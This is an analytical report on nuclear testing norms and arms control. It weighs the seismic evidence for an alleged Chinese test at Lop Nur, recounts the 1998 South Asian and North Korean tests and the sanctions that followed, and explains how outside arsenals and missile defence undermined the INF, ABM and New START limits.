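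The magnitude is also uncertain. Rombach gives the 2.75 as a Richter magnitude, while the formula requires a body-wave magnitude, and the two scales can differ by several tenths for small events. A difference of 0.3 would raise or lower the hard-rock yield by a factor of 2.5. With only one good station, analysts cannot average out the effects of the particular path the waves took. The calculation shows that the signal is compatible with a muffled test of a few hundred tons, but it cannot show that one took place, because the decoupling factor applies only if the cavity existed.

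### Other explanations

Rombach goes further than NORSAR. He argues that the signal resembles neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast, and that the second event, twelve seconds after the first, was the cavity collapsing. He adds that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because lawful experiments are much weaker.

That last step is circular because he gets the high yield by assuming the cavity. Without that assumption, the signal corresponds to between five tons and a few tens of tons, which ordinary explosives can produce. NNSA used 16 tons of chemical explosive in its Nevada experiment. The collapse theory also fits poorly with strong muffling, which works best when the cavity walls stay intact. Partial muffling is still possible, as is a small earthquake followed by another.

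Rodgers and Bermudez suggest several explanations for such a test, if China conducted one. China might have been checking that a warhead would not go off in an accident, developing smaller warheads, or learning what another country's hidden test would look like. A safety experiment might also have produced more energy than intended. Rombach thinks weapon design is the most likely motive, because a safety test would rarely need a yield of hundreds of tons. Coulomb-C shows that a safety test could reach that size by accident, but Washington alleges a continuing programme, which a single mishap would not explain.

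China has denied the charge outright but has not said what, if anything, happened at Lop Nur that afternoon, which does not help its case. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the claim seriously because it fits the activity at the site and may draw on secret intelligence. The public evidence makes it reasonable to suspect a Chinese test, but not to conclude that one took place.

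### The order to test "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, before most of this evidence was public, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons. In the preceding days Russia had announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing warheads. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

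Trump then said he did not want the United States to be the only country not testing. According to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets a year later, he named Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan as countries that were testing. Neither North Korea nor Pakistan had acknowledged a test for years. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. But in February 2026, DiNanno mentioned the president's order immediately before he accused China, and US officials said the United States would match Chinese low-yield tests.

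Putin responded to the ambiguity on 5 November 2025 by telling his officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for testing. His defence minister had recommended starting work at Novaya Zemlya at once, but Putin did not order a test. A year later the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, Comănescu reported. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called a possible American withdrawal from the CTBT an open threat to global security, according to the Russian news site 72News.

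The chemical blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 was the most visible American response so far. NNSA released radioactive tracers with the blast and recorded it with seismometers, sound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers. An agency spokesperson told CNN that it was the second in a multi-year series imitating the alleged Chinese test, in a report Scripps News carried as *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. The measurements should show how weak the signal from a known charge in a cavity is, the least certain step in the calculation above. When it announced the experiment, NNSA stated as fact that China had tested in 2020.

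### Has the norm survived, or is it being emptied from below?

A state that hides a test expects to be harmed if the test is discovered. DiNanno said that China had muffled its explosions because it knew they violated its commitments. Hiding a test also limits its size, because a larger yield needs a larger cavity and is easier to detect. A test of a few hundred tons can help with low-yield weapons and design codes, but it cannot prove a radically new strategic warhead. On this reading, the norm has held where it matters most, and governments have been able to cheat a little without anyone having to give up the halt.

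The same facts also support a less comforting reading. If the American claims are right, the tests have grown from possible experiments in 2018 to preparations for yields of hundreds of tons, a range where designers learn a good deal. States that keep strictly to zero yield are at a disadvantage, and their governments will face demands to catch up. The words "on an equal basis" make each rival's suspected breach a standard for American conduct. Russia has promised to answer any American test, so such a test would give it a reason to test openly.

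So far the first reading fits events better, as a comparison with the INF Treaty shows. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking that treaty in July 2014 and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. It has accused Russia of small nuclear tests since 2019, for well over seven years, but has not tested. Russia could aim the banned missile at Europe, whereas the alleged tests would have given it knowledge that the United States already had in greater quantity. The United States also stood to gain missiles by leaving the INF Treaty, while most experts expect a general return to testing to reduce its lead.

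That restraint depends on an American calculation that could change if China demonstrated new warheads that cannot be explained with old data, or if a president valued the political effect of a test more than the technical lead. The first reading also assumes that breaches occurred. If none did, the norm has been stronger than its critics claim, and the accusations are doing the most to weaken it.

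### Visits, definitions and thresholds

The Biden administration invited observers from China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined. American officials had also suggested in 2023 that each side could place radiation detectors near the other's subcritical experiments. A growing chain reaction gives off far more neutrons and gamma rays than one that dies out, so the detectors could confirm that an experiment stayed subcritical. This would work only for experiments that the host announced.

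Visits are under discussion again. Scripps News reported in October that US and Chinese officials had talked informally this year about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and that the American side was open to including test sites. One source said China had raised the idea first. Trump and Xi did not discuss it when they met in September. Former US officials suspected Beijing mainly wanted a good atmosphere before the summit, while the Chinese outlet Guancha presented the idea as a way to build trust, not a step towards arms reductions. A US official said Washington was drafting a proposal for verifying that countries are not conducting low-yield tests, and might share it with the other four powers before the end of the year.

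Rodgers and Bermudez want the five powers to agree on a definition of a nuclear test and to open Novaya Zemlya, Lop Nur and the Nevada site to one another. Rombach suggests that China could share more data from its monitoring stations and give notice of large underground civilian blasts. These steps would cost little and would make future signals easier to interpret.

More controversially, Rodgers and Bermudez would consider permitting very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring if the US administration insists on testing. They prefer this to unrestrained secret testing but accept that it might weaken the norm against testing. It would also replace a total ban with a size limit, and Washington and Moscow spent much of the 1980s arguing over whether Soviet tests exceeded an earlier limit. Monitors would have to distinguish a 450-ton test from a 550-ton one, near the smallest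 size at which the worldwide monitoring network is reliable. Every state would also gain the right to conduct tests that help it design weapons.

An inspection could still resolve the 2020 allegation. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive debris in its cavity for decades, and the CTBT, once in force, would let inspectors drill for samples. Nothing made public about the proposed US–Chinese visits suggests that they would include drilling.

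## How the testing norm survived the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests

The norm against testing, the expectation that governments will refrain whether or not a treaty binds them, survived the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. All three tested openly after the CTBT had opened for signature, and announced the results. No major power responded with an acknowledged test of its own, although the first of these Indian tests lifted the 1992 American ban on testing. Washington accuses Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny.

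### India and Pakistan in May 1998

India set off three nuclear devices at once under the Rajasthan desert on 11 May 1998, its first tests since 1974. *India's tests* (Parliament of Australia, 1999) reports that the Indian agencies responsible announced a thermonuclear device of about 43 kilotons, a fission device of about 12 kilotons and a third of less than one. India set off two more devices, both small, on 13 May. The *Indian government statement on nuclear tests* (1998) said that these would supply data for computer simulation and subcritical experiments, and that the planned series was complete. India was already preparing to replace testing with these methods, as the major powers had.

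Pakistan responded 17 days after the first Indian explosions. It announced five explosions on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May.

Seismologists doubted the figures that India and Pakistan announced. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*, the seismologist Terry Wallace put Pakistan's two rounds of tests at 9 to 12 kilotons and 4 to 6 kilotons, about a quarter of what Pakistan had announced. Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) reported that American researchers had concluded that India exploded three devices, not five. But foreign stations can miss explosions as small as those India announced for 13 May, so the lack of a signal does not prove that India invented them.

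The argument over the larger Indian tests lasted longer. India claimed a total of 55 kilotons for the tests of 11 May, while scientists at the US weapons laboratories estimated 15 to 25, according to Physics Today (1998). Indian scientists replied that the seismic body waves from the two largest explosions had interfered with each other, making the total look smaller. *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998* (Douglas et al., 2001) calls some of the assumptions behind the Indian estimate unjustified, including one about this interference.

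India's main nuclear laboratory also offered a second calculation, in the BARC Newsletter (1998). It used the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, which measures waves that travel along the ground, and this relation:

Ms = 2.14 + 0.84 × log10(Y)

The average Ms of 3.62 implies a yield of 58 kilotons, since (3.62 − 2.14) / 0.84 = 1.76 and 10^1.76 ≈ 58. The laboratory called this a perfect match with its announced figure. But the US Geological Survey's individual readings ranged from 3.4 to 3.8, which the same formula converts to yields of 32 to 95 kilotons. The match therefore shows only that the Indian claim is possible.

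These doubts gave India a reason to test again. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), P. K. Iyengar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, argued in 2000 that the fusion fuel had burnt only partially and called for another test. K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who helped run the 1998 tests, made a similar case in 2009. The government rejected their account, and India has not tested since 1998.

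### The Security Council and the sanctions

On 29 May 1998 the Security Council's president called the tests contrary to the "de facto moratorium" on nuclear testing (Kyodo, *Text of U.N. Security Council resolution on N-tests*, 1998). Eight days later the Council unanimously condemned them in Resolution 1172 (United Nations, *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted*, 1998). It demanded that India and Pakistan stop testing and called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them. It also said that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which reserves that status for the five major powers.

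The resolution also called on all states not to test, so the five major powers had voted to restate a rule that also applied to them. It imposed no sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, now foreign minister, said the economic sanctions other countries had imposed were unjustified.

India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told parliament on 8 June 1998 that the demand to stop testing was redundant because India had already begun a voluntary moratorium. He was willing to explore making it legally binding. The Acronym Institute's *6 June Security Council Resolution, 8 June Indian Response* (1998) includes his speech and the reply of Pakistan's ambassador, who objected that a treaty's provisions cannot be enforced on states outside it. According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan has since observed a moratorium too and has said it will not be the first in the region to resume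 testing. Both countries rejected the Security Council's call to give up their weapons programmes, and each now has well over a hundred warheads.

American law required tougher measures. The Glenn Amendment, which applies when a state other than the five major powers explodes a nuclear device, required the United States to end most aid, arms sales and government credit, and to oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank. Fourteen other countries suspended aid (Morrow and Carriere, *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, 1999). Japan's cuts were by far the largest, including $1.2 billion in loans to India.

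India could absorb the loss. Its net capital inflow from April to June was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, or around 1% of GDP, but it raised over $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad. Morrow and Carriere attributed much of the fall in Indian share prices to the government's economic policy. Pakistan was far more vulnerable because it depended on the International Monetary Fund, which had yet to pay out $1.2 billion of an agreed credit. Once the United States and its partners blocked the money, Pakistan's foreign exchange reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November.

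The United States soon began to lift the sanctions. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat and was due to hold auctions in mid-July, so the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credits. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* notes that the House hardly mentioned non-proliferation when it debated the measure. The Senate then voted to let the president waive other sanctions while John Glenn, the amendment's author, was away training for a space shuttle flight. President Clinton waived some in November and more, mostly for India, in October 1999. *India and Pakistan* (Rennack 2002) reports that President George W. Bush lifted the rest on 22 September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

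Congress did keep one threat in place in *Section 2799aa-2* of the U.S. Code, under which the waivers stop applying to either country if it tests again.

The sanctions did not cause India's moratorium. Vajpayee announced it before the United States published the details on 18 June, though India knew roughly what American law required. In September India and Pakistan both indicated they were ready to sign the CTBT, but neither did. Morrow and Carriere thought Washington eased the sanctions too quickly to provide a good test of their influence on policy.

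### North Korea's six tests

North Korea never signed the CTBT either. It joined the NPT but announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. The yields below come from applying the hard-rock relation used earlier for the 2017 test to the US Geological Survey's magnitudes.

| Test | Magnitude | Yield (kilotons) | Council's response | Main new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | 0.6 | Resolution 1718, 14 October 2006 | Bans sales of heavy weapons and luxury goods to North Korea |
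| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 2 | Resolution 1874, 12 June 2009 | Bans all North Korean arms exports |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | 7 | Resolution 2094, 7 March 2013 | Restricts banking and cash transfers |
| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | 7 | Resolution 2270, 2 March 2016 | Restricts coal and iron exports, requires inspection of all cargo |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 14 | Resolution 2321, 30 November 2016 | Caps coal exports |
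| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 290 | Resolution 2375, 11 September 2017 | Bans textile exports, caps sales of refined oil |

These yield estimates are as rough as the earlier ones for 2017, but the increase is clear. North Korea told China to expect about four kilotons from its 2006 test, which produced much less. By 2017 it had a device many times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

All six resolutions passed unanimously, with Chinese and Russian votes. China's support matters because it accounts for around 90% of North Korea's trade. The early sanctions were narrow and China enforced them loosely, but the measures of 2016 and 2017 covered North Korea's main exports, and its sales to China fell by almost 90% in 2018.

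In April 2018 Kim Jong Un announced an end to nuclear tests and intercontinental missile launches. His party called the decision a contribution to worldwide disarmament and promised to join international efforts to halt testing completely. The following month North Korea blew up the entrances to its test tunnels in front of foreign journalists. At the start of 2020 Kim said he no longer felt bound by the moratorium, and he resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022. North Korea has reopened part of the test site but has not acknowledged another nuclear test.

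Sanctions alone do not explain North Korea's pause in testing. They failed to prevent five more tests after the first, and they have weakened since 2018. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the UN experts who monitored compliance. Kim said in 2018 that North Korea no longer needed to test because it had finished developing its warheads. He was also preparing to meet President Trump, and the 2017 explosion had damaged the mountain at the test site. China's likely anger may also deter another test, but it is hard to tell from outside how much.

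### Why the major powers did not follow

These tests gave the major powers no military reason to resume testing. American and Russian designers could not learn from a test in India whether their own warheads worked, and another test in Nevada would not have made an Indian or North Korean weapon less dangerous. The major powers already had large arsenals of proven weapons to deter an attack. China had the most reason for concern, because India had cited China when it explained its tests to Clinton. But China had already tested weapons of several megatons, far more than even the yield India claimed.

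India's tests provoked Pakistan to test because Pakistan was India's main adversary and had never openly demonstrated a weapon, so it could gain something by responding. Its government was also under heavy pressure at home to do so. No other country was in that position. Japan and South Korea, the neighbours most exposed to North Korea, rely on American nuclear protection and have no nuclear weapons to test.

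When American officials have considered testing, they have had stronger rivals in mind. In May 2020 the first Trump administration discussed a "rapid test" to pressure Russia and China in arms control talks, The Washington Post reported at the time. The target was not North Korea, which had tested less than three years earlier.

It also helped that none of the three had signed the CTBT, so their tests did not break a promise made under it. The signatories could condemn the tests without concluding that their main rivals' signatures were worthless. The 1992 law allowed the United States to resume testing once another country had tested, but by May 1998 Clinton had already sent the treaty to the Senate. An American test would have ended any chance of ratifying a treaty he wanted and brought him little in return.

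Other governments could punish the tester with sanctions, even half-hearted ones, which reduced the pressure on them to show disapproval by testing themselves. After testing, each of the three also described its restraint in terms the norm's supporters could accept. India offered to make its moratorium a legal obligation, Pakistan promised not to resume first, and North Korea spoke of a worldwide halt. India and North Korea gave up little by doing this, since both said they had finished the tests they needed. But it meant that none of the three went on defending a general right to test, a position that might have attracted other countries.

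The major powers have also continued to restate the rule against testing. In September 2016, six days after North Korea's fifth test, the five permanent members of the Security Council issued a joint statement that a nuclear explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT. Later that month, the Security Council noted the statement in its first resolution devoted to the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. The statement and the resolution both marked the treaty's twentieth anniversary, so they were not simply a reply to North Korea.

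### The critics' case

Critics of the norm argue that a state determined to test has been able to withstand the penalties. The United States lifted almost all its economic sanctions on India and Pakistan within six months of their 1998 tests. By October 1999 Pakistan was in a better position under US non-proliferation law than at any time since 1990, because a new power to waive sanctions also covered those that predated its tests.

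India later received something close to a reward. In 2005 the United States agreed to seek civil nuclear trade with it. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' nuclear export rules, exempted India from its ban on selling reactors and fuel to countries that do not accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India gained access to a market that NPT members had given up nuclear weapons to enter, although it had refused to join the treaty and had tested weapons.

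The criticism is right about the NPT but less convincing about testing. India reaffirmed its moratorium in 2005 and again the day before the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted its exemption. The 2006 American law that made the deal possible ends the cooperation if India tests, so India has more to lose from another test than it did in 1998. This may be one reason it ignored the scientists who wanted to repeat the thermonuclear test. Pakistan received no such exemption and has also refrained from testing, so trade cannot be the whole explanation.

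Critics also point out that nine states now have nuclear weapons, but only North Korea built its first weapon after 1996. India had tested in 1974, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Israel is believed to have had weapons since the 1960s. The Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 brought existing programmes into the open. A test ban is also a poor way to stop a state from building a simple fission bomb, which may work without testing.

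A harder objection is that states may test when they need to and stop when they have enough, regardless of the norm. India and North Korea both declared a moratorium once they had what they wanted. India's restraint since then is the best evidence against this view, because some of its weapons scientists said that testing was unfinished. But this is only one case, and the Indian government has always maintained that its thermonuclear device worked.

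### What a test by a major power would change

If one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states tested, it would breach the test ban treaty it signed, and the test would matter militarily to the other four. Russia has already promised to test if the United States does, and China would have much to learn from resuming tests.

The Security Council could not punish one of its five permanent members as it punished North Korea, because each can veto its resolutions. The Glenn Amendment does not apply to them either. The United States has also been the main organiser of sanctions against states that test, a role it would find hard to keep after a test of its own. In October 2025, the day after Trump ordered testing to resume, the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN committee resolution supporting the moratorium and the CTBT.

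If the major powers resumed testing, the smaller nuclear powers would have a better excuse to do the same. Indian scientists who doubt that the 1998 device worked as claimed could argue that the major powers had abandoned the norm, and the United States would struggle to justify ending nuclear trade with India over a test when it had tested too. If India tested, Pakistan's promise not to test first would no longer restrain it.

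Yet even tests by major powers have not always led others to test. In July 1993 Clinton warned that if another country tested, he would have the government prepare to resume US testing. China tested that October and six more times by July 1996, and France tested six times in the same period. Clinton kept the moratorium, and Russia and Britain did not test either. But the test ban negotiations were under way for most of that time, and both France and China had said they would stop when the treaty was ready. A government that resumed testing now would have no such end point.

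## Outside arsenals and missile defence as causes of collapse

The testing halt survived nuclear tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, but an arsenal ceiling is far more vulnerable to what states outside the agreement do. A government accepts a limit on its weapons when it thinks the permitted number is enough. The number it needs depends on what other states hold and on how many warheads an enemy could shoot down. New START capped American and Russian numbers but did not limit China's arsenal or American missile defences, and both have grown.

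### A worked example

Nuclear planners usually size a force for the case in which the enemy strikes first, counting the warheads that would survive the attack, get past any defences and reach their targets. According to *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, American strategy requires enough forces to survive a large-scale strike that catches them off alert, and the ability to destroy some of the enemy's nuclear weapons.

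Suppose that states A and B agree on a ceiling of 1,000 warheads each (all numbers here are invented). A surprise attack by either would leave the other with 300, mostly on submarines at sea. Each government thinks that the threat of 200 warheads reaching the attacker's territory would deter the attack. Neither has missile defences, so all 300 would arrive, and both can accept the ceiling.

Then state C, which never joined the agreement, builds 600 warheads. A now has to consider an attack by B and C together. Their combined forces could hit bases that B alone could not cover, so only 250 of A's warheads would survive. A wants 100 warheads for C on top of the 200 for B. To have 300 left when only a quarter survive, A needs 1,200. B has kept to the agreement, but the ceiling is now too low for A. If A builds up to 1,200, B faces a larger force and has its own reason to leave.

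Suppose instead that C does not attack, but A builds interceptors able to stop 150 warheads. They would stop only 15% of B's full force, but half of the 300 warheads B would have left after a first strike by A. B would need about 1,170 warheads to be sure that 200 arrived. C is in a worse position because it keeps its missiles on land, where only a tenth would survive, and A's interceptors could stop all 60 surviving warheads. For 20 to arrive, C would need 1,700 warheads, or missiles that are harder to destroy.

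| Situation | Holds | Survive | Intercepted | Arrive | Needed | Force that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, facing each other only | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| A, facing B and C together | 1,000 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 300 | 1,200 |
| B, facing A's interceptors | 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 200 | about 1,170 |
| C, facing A's interceptors | 600 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 1,700 |

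Real interceptors miss, and attackers can confuse them with decoys. The number of warheads "needed" is also a political judgement, and people who think a few dozen would deter anyone see no problem in any row of the table. The example shows only the direction of the effect that outside arsenals and defences have, and why a defence too weak to stop a full attack can still alarm a state that expects to be hit first.

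A test ban is much less exposed to these pressures. If C doubles its arsenal, A may want more warheads, but it can build more of a type it has already tested. China has probably expanded its arsenal this way. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that its newest large missiles could carry warheads developed before China stopped testing, while significantly different designs would probably need new tests.

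### China's missiles and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty kept American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles at zero while China built a large force of them. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then the US commander in the Pacific, told the Senate that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95% of which would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries, some of them near Russia, were acquiring missiles that the treaty denied to Russia. That year Moscow and Washington jointly invited other states to join, but none did. China would have had to destroy most of its missiles, whereas the US and Russia had already destroyed the ones the treaty banned.

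When Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he named China as well as Russia. His national security adviser, John Bolton, called it a bilateral treaty in a world where many states had intermediate-range missiles. The formal case for withdrawal still rested on Russia's 9M729 missile.

It is hard to say how much China influenced the US decision to leave the treaty. China already had a large missile force when the Obama administration accused Russia of a violation in 2014, yet that administration chose to stay in. But the day after the treaty ended in August 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place new ground-launched missiles in Asia, ideally within months. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, its first overseas deployment of one since the treaty ended. The Russian missile gave Washington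 a legal reason to leave and helped it win the support of its NATO allies. China's missiles made the treaty less worth rescuing, since even full Russian compliance would have left the United States without land-based missiles in Asia.

### China's growth and the limit of 1,550

The Pentagon estimated that China had warheads numbering in the low 200s in 2020, more than 400 in 2022 and more than 600 in 2024. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate about 620. That is about 40% of New START's limit of 1,550, up from about 13% in 2020. The comparison overstates China's readiness, because the limit applied to deployed warheads and China is thought to store nearly all of its warheads separately from their missiles.

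China's buildup affects American planning largely by adding targets. Satellite images show about 320 silos in China's three new missile fields. Aiming two warheads at each, a common rule for hitting hardened silos, would take about 640 warheads, or two-fifths of the number New START let the United States deploy. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the growing number of targets in China justified a modest increase in the warheads on existing missiles. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026) goes further and recommends a force able to deliver roughly 2,400 deployed warheads in the near term, about 55% above the old limit.

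The demand for more warheads had support in both parties. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, President Biden's senior arms control adviser, said that the United States might need to deploy more in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. But Biden did not order an increase in his nuclear planning guidance that year.

Some American analysts think the existing force can already cover China. In 2013 the Obama administration concluded that the United States could safely cut its deployed warheads by up to a third, and these analysts argue that the warheads it could have cut now provide the margin needed for China. The Arms Control Association considers the present force more than sufficient to deter any adversary. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doubts that more warheads would help, because Russia and China could add more too, leaving the United States no better off.

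The forecasts are also uncertain. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2022 it projected about 1,500 by 2035, but it has left that figure out of its reports since 2023. Kristensen and colleagues write that the 2035 estimate appears to assume that China's arsenal will keep growing at its 2019 to 2023 rate. They can reproduce the present total of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos. American forecasters have been wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number China has still not reached.

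The supply of fissile material also limits China's arsenal. China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons in 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Kristensen and colleagues think this could be enough for about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but that a much larger arsenal would need new production. By some estimates, two fast-breeder reactors in Fujian could supply more than 330 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year if they work as planned. China says the reactors are for civilian use only.

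Whether China is heading for nuclear parity with the United States depends on which American warheads one counts. The Council on Foreign Relations says China could reach parity by 2035. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence for that, because even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the American stockpile. But 1,500 would nearly match the number that New START allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy, and a planner in Washington is likely to compare China's future force with that number.

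### Who would have to join a new treaty

Trump has wanted China in a nuclear treaty since his first term. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American delegation put Chinese flags in front of empty seats and published a photograph of them. His second administration has kept up the demand, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has cited China's "vast and rapidly growing stockpile".

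China's position on joining nuclear arms talks has hardly changed. In July 2020, a senior Chinese diplomat said that China would gladly take part the day after the United States came down to China's level. On the day New START expired, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China's nuclear strength was nowhere near that of the United States or Russia and that it would not join disarmament negotiations for now, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

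The refusal stems partly from the unequal size of the three arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia has 4,400 usable warheads, the United States 3,700 and China 620, as Коммерсантъ reported. A freeze at those numbers would hold China at about a sixth of the American stockpile. An equal limit would either let China's arsenal grow several times over or require the other two to cut theirs by more than 80%. Washington, Moscow and Beijing would each reject at least one of these options.

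*Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, gives a reason for China's secrecy that better treaty terms might not remove. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its small force must survive an attack before it can retaliate, and secrecy helps it do so. Declaring where the missiles are would give an attacker a list of targets. The explanation fits China's behaviour, although a larger force, partly at sea, should make openness less dangerous over time.

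Russia has demanded that any wider agreement count the weapons of Britain and France, both US allies in NATO. Both refuse and, like China, cite the gap between their arsenals and those of the United States and Russia. According to Kommersant, France has about 290 warheads and Britain about 225, which together make about a third of what New START allowed Russia to deploy. In 2021 Britain also raised its self-imposed limit to 260 warheads, after years of planning to go down to 180.

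The Soviet Union made the same demand in the early 1980s, when it wanted to count 162 British and French missiles in the INF negotiations. It dropped the demand in 1986, and the treaty was signed a year later. The Soviet Union had some 40,000 warheads at the time, so a few hundred outside the agreement made little difference. The deeper the two largest powers cut, the more the smaller arsenals matter. Each new participant would also have rivals outside the agreement, since India watches China's arsenal and Pakistan watches India's.

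### The ABM Treaty and START II

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on the same day. One froze their missile launchers. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, later reduced to one site. The limit on defences supported the freeze, because if neither side could stop more than a few warheads, neither had to build more missiles to be sure some would get through.

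The ABM Treaty also weakened one reason for nuclear testing. Early interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and the largest American underground test, of about five megatons in Alaska in 1971, tested one of these warheads. Modern American interceptors destroy their targets by colliding with them. A government can therefore expand its defences today without testing a warhead for them, which is one reason missile defence has put pressure on arsenal ceilings but not on the testing halt.

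President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. He wanted to defend the country against missiles from terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea, which had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. Here too, states outside a bilateral treaty gave one party a reason to leave.

The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. Russia and the United States had signed the treaty in 1993 to cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads and to ban land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The Russian parliament approved it only in 2000, with conditions tied to the ABM Treaty. The United States never met those conditions, so START II never entered into force.

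START II is the clearest case of missile defence ending an offensive limit, but two facts weaken it. First, Russia had another reason to leave. START II banned the missiles that carried most of Russia's warheads, and Russia could not afford the hundreds of new single-warhead missiles it would have needed to stay level. Second, Russia did not leave START I, although the Soviet Union had declared in 1991 that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would justify doing so. Three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, Putin also signed the 2002 treaty that set new, looser limits on warheads. At the time Russia had several thousand deployed warheads and the United States had no working defence of its territory, so planned interceptors did not yet change how many Russian warheads would get through.

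### From the New START preamble to Golden Dome

The dispute came back in the New START negotiations. Russia wanted limits on missile defence and the United States refused, so they settled for a non-binding sentence in the preamble. In it, they recognised an "interrelationship between strategic offensive arms and strategic defensive arms" that would grow as arsenals shrank, and said that current defences did not undermine either side's forces. The only binding rule on the subject barred both countries from putting interceptors into launchers built for long-range missiles. Russia stated separately that the treaty could last only if the United States did not expand its defences, and the United States replied that the statement had no legal force.

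The American system that followed has stayed small. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend its territory against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, as planners have often assumed, it could engage eleven. That may matter against North Korea, but it hardly does against a Russian force of 1,550 warheads.

In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons and called them a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. One was Avangard, a warhead-carrying glider that manoeuvres on its way down so that defenders cannot predict its path. Another, the Sarmat missile, is meant to have the range to approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the main warning radars. Putin also announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo.

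New START covered Avangard and Sarmat because both use long-range ballistic missiles, but the cruise missile and the torpedo fell outside its definitions. Fear of American defences had thus led Russia to develop weapons that the treaty did not count, which made the treaty less valuable to Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations lists these systems among the subjects American negotiators should raise in any new talks.

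In January 2025 Trump ordered a much more ambitious defence, now called Golden Dome. Earlier administrations had said that homeland interceptors were for states like North Korea and that nuclear deterrence would deal with Russia and China. Trump's order also covered attacks by "peer" adversaries. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit a missile in its first minutes of flight, before it releases its warheads and decoys. Satellites in low orbit are always moving, so only a few are near any given launch site at any moment. A defender therefore needs many in orbit for each missile it wants to stop.

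Trump put the cost at $175 billion in May 2025. The same month, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that orbital interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles from a country like North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. A shield against hundreds of Russian missiles is therefore a distant prospect, if it is possible at all. But missiles and submarines stay in service for decades, so Russian and Chinese planners deciding what to build now have to consider the defences the US might have in the 2040s.

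China and Russia condemned the plan in a joint statement in May 2025, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. They objected to interceptors in orbit and to American plans for destroying missiles before launch. In the worked example, attacks before launch would reduce how many warheads survive, and interceptors would then reduce how many of those arrive. The combination threatens China most because it has the smallest force of the three, and Portal Obronny lists giving up missile defence among China's conditions for talks.

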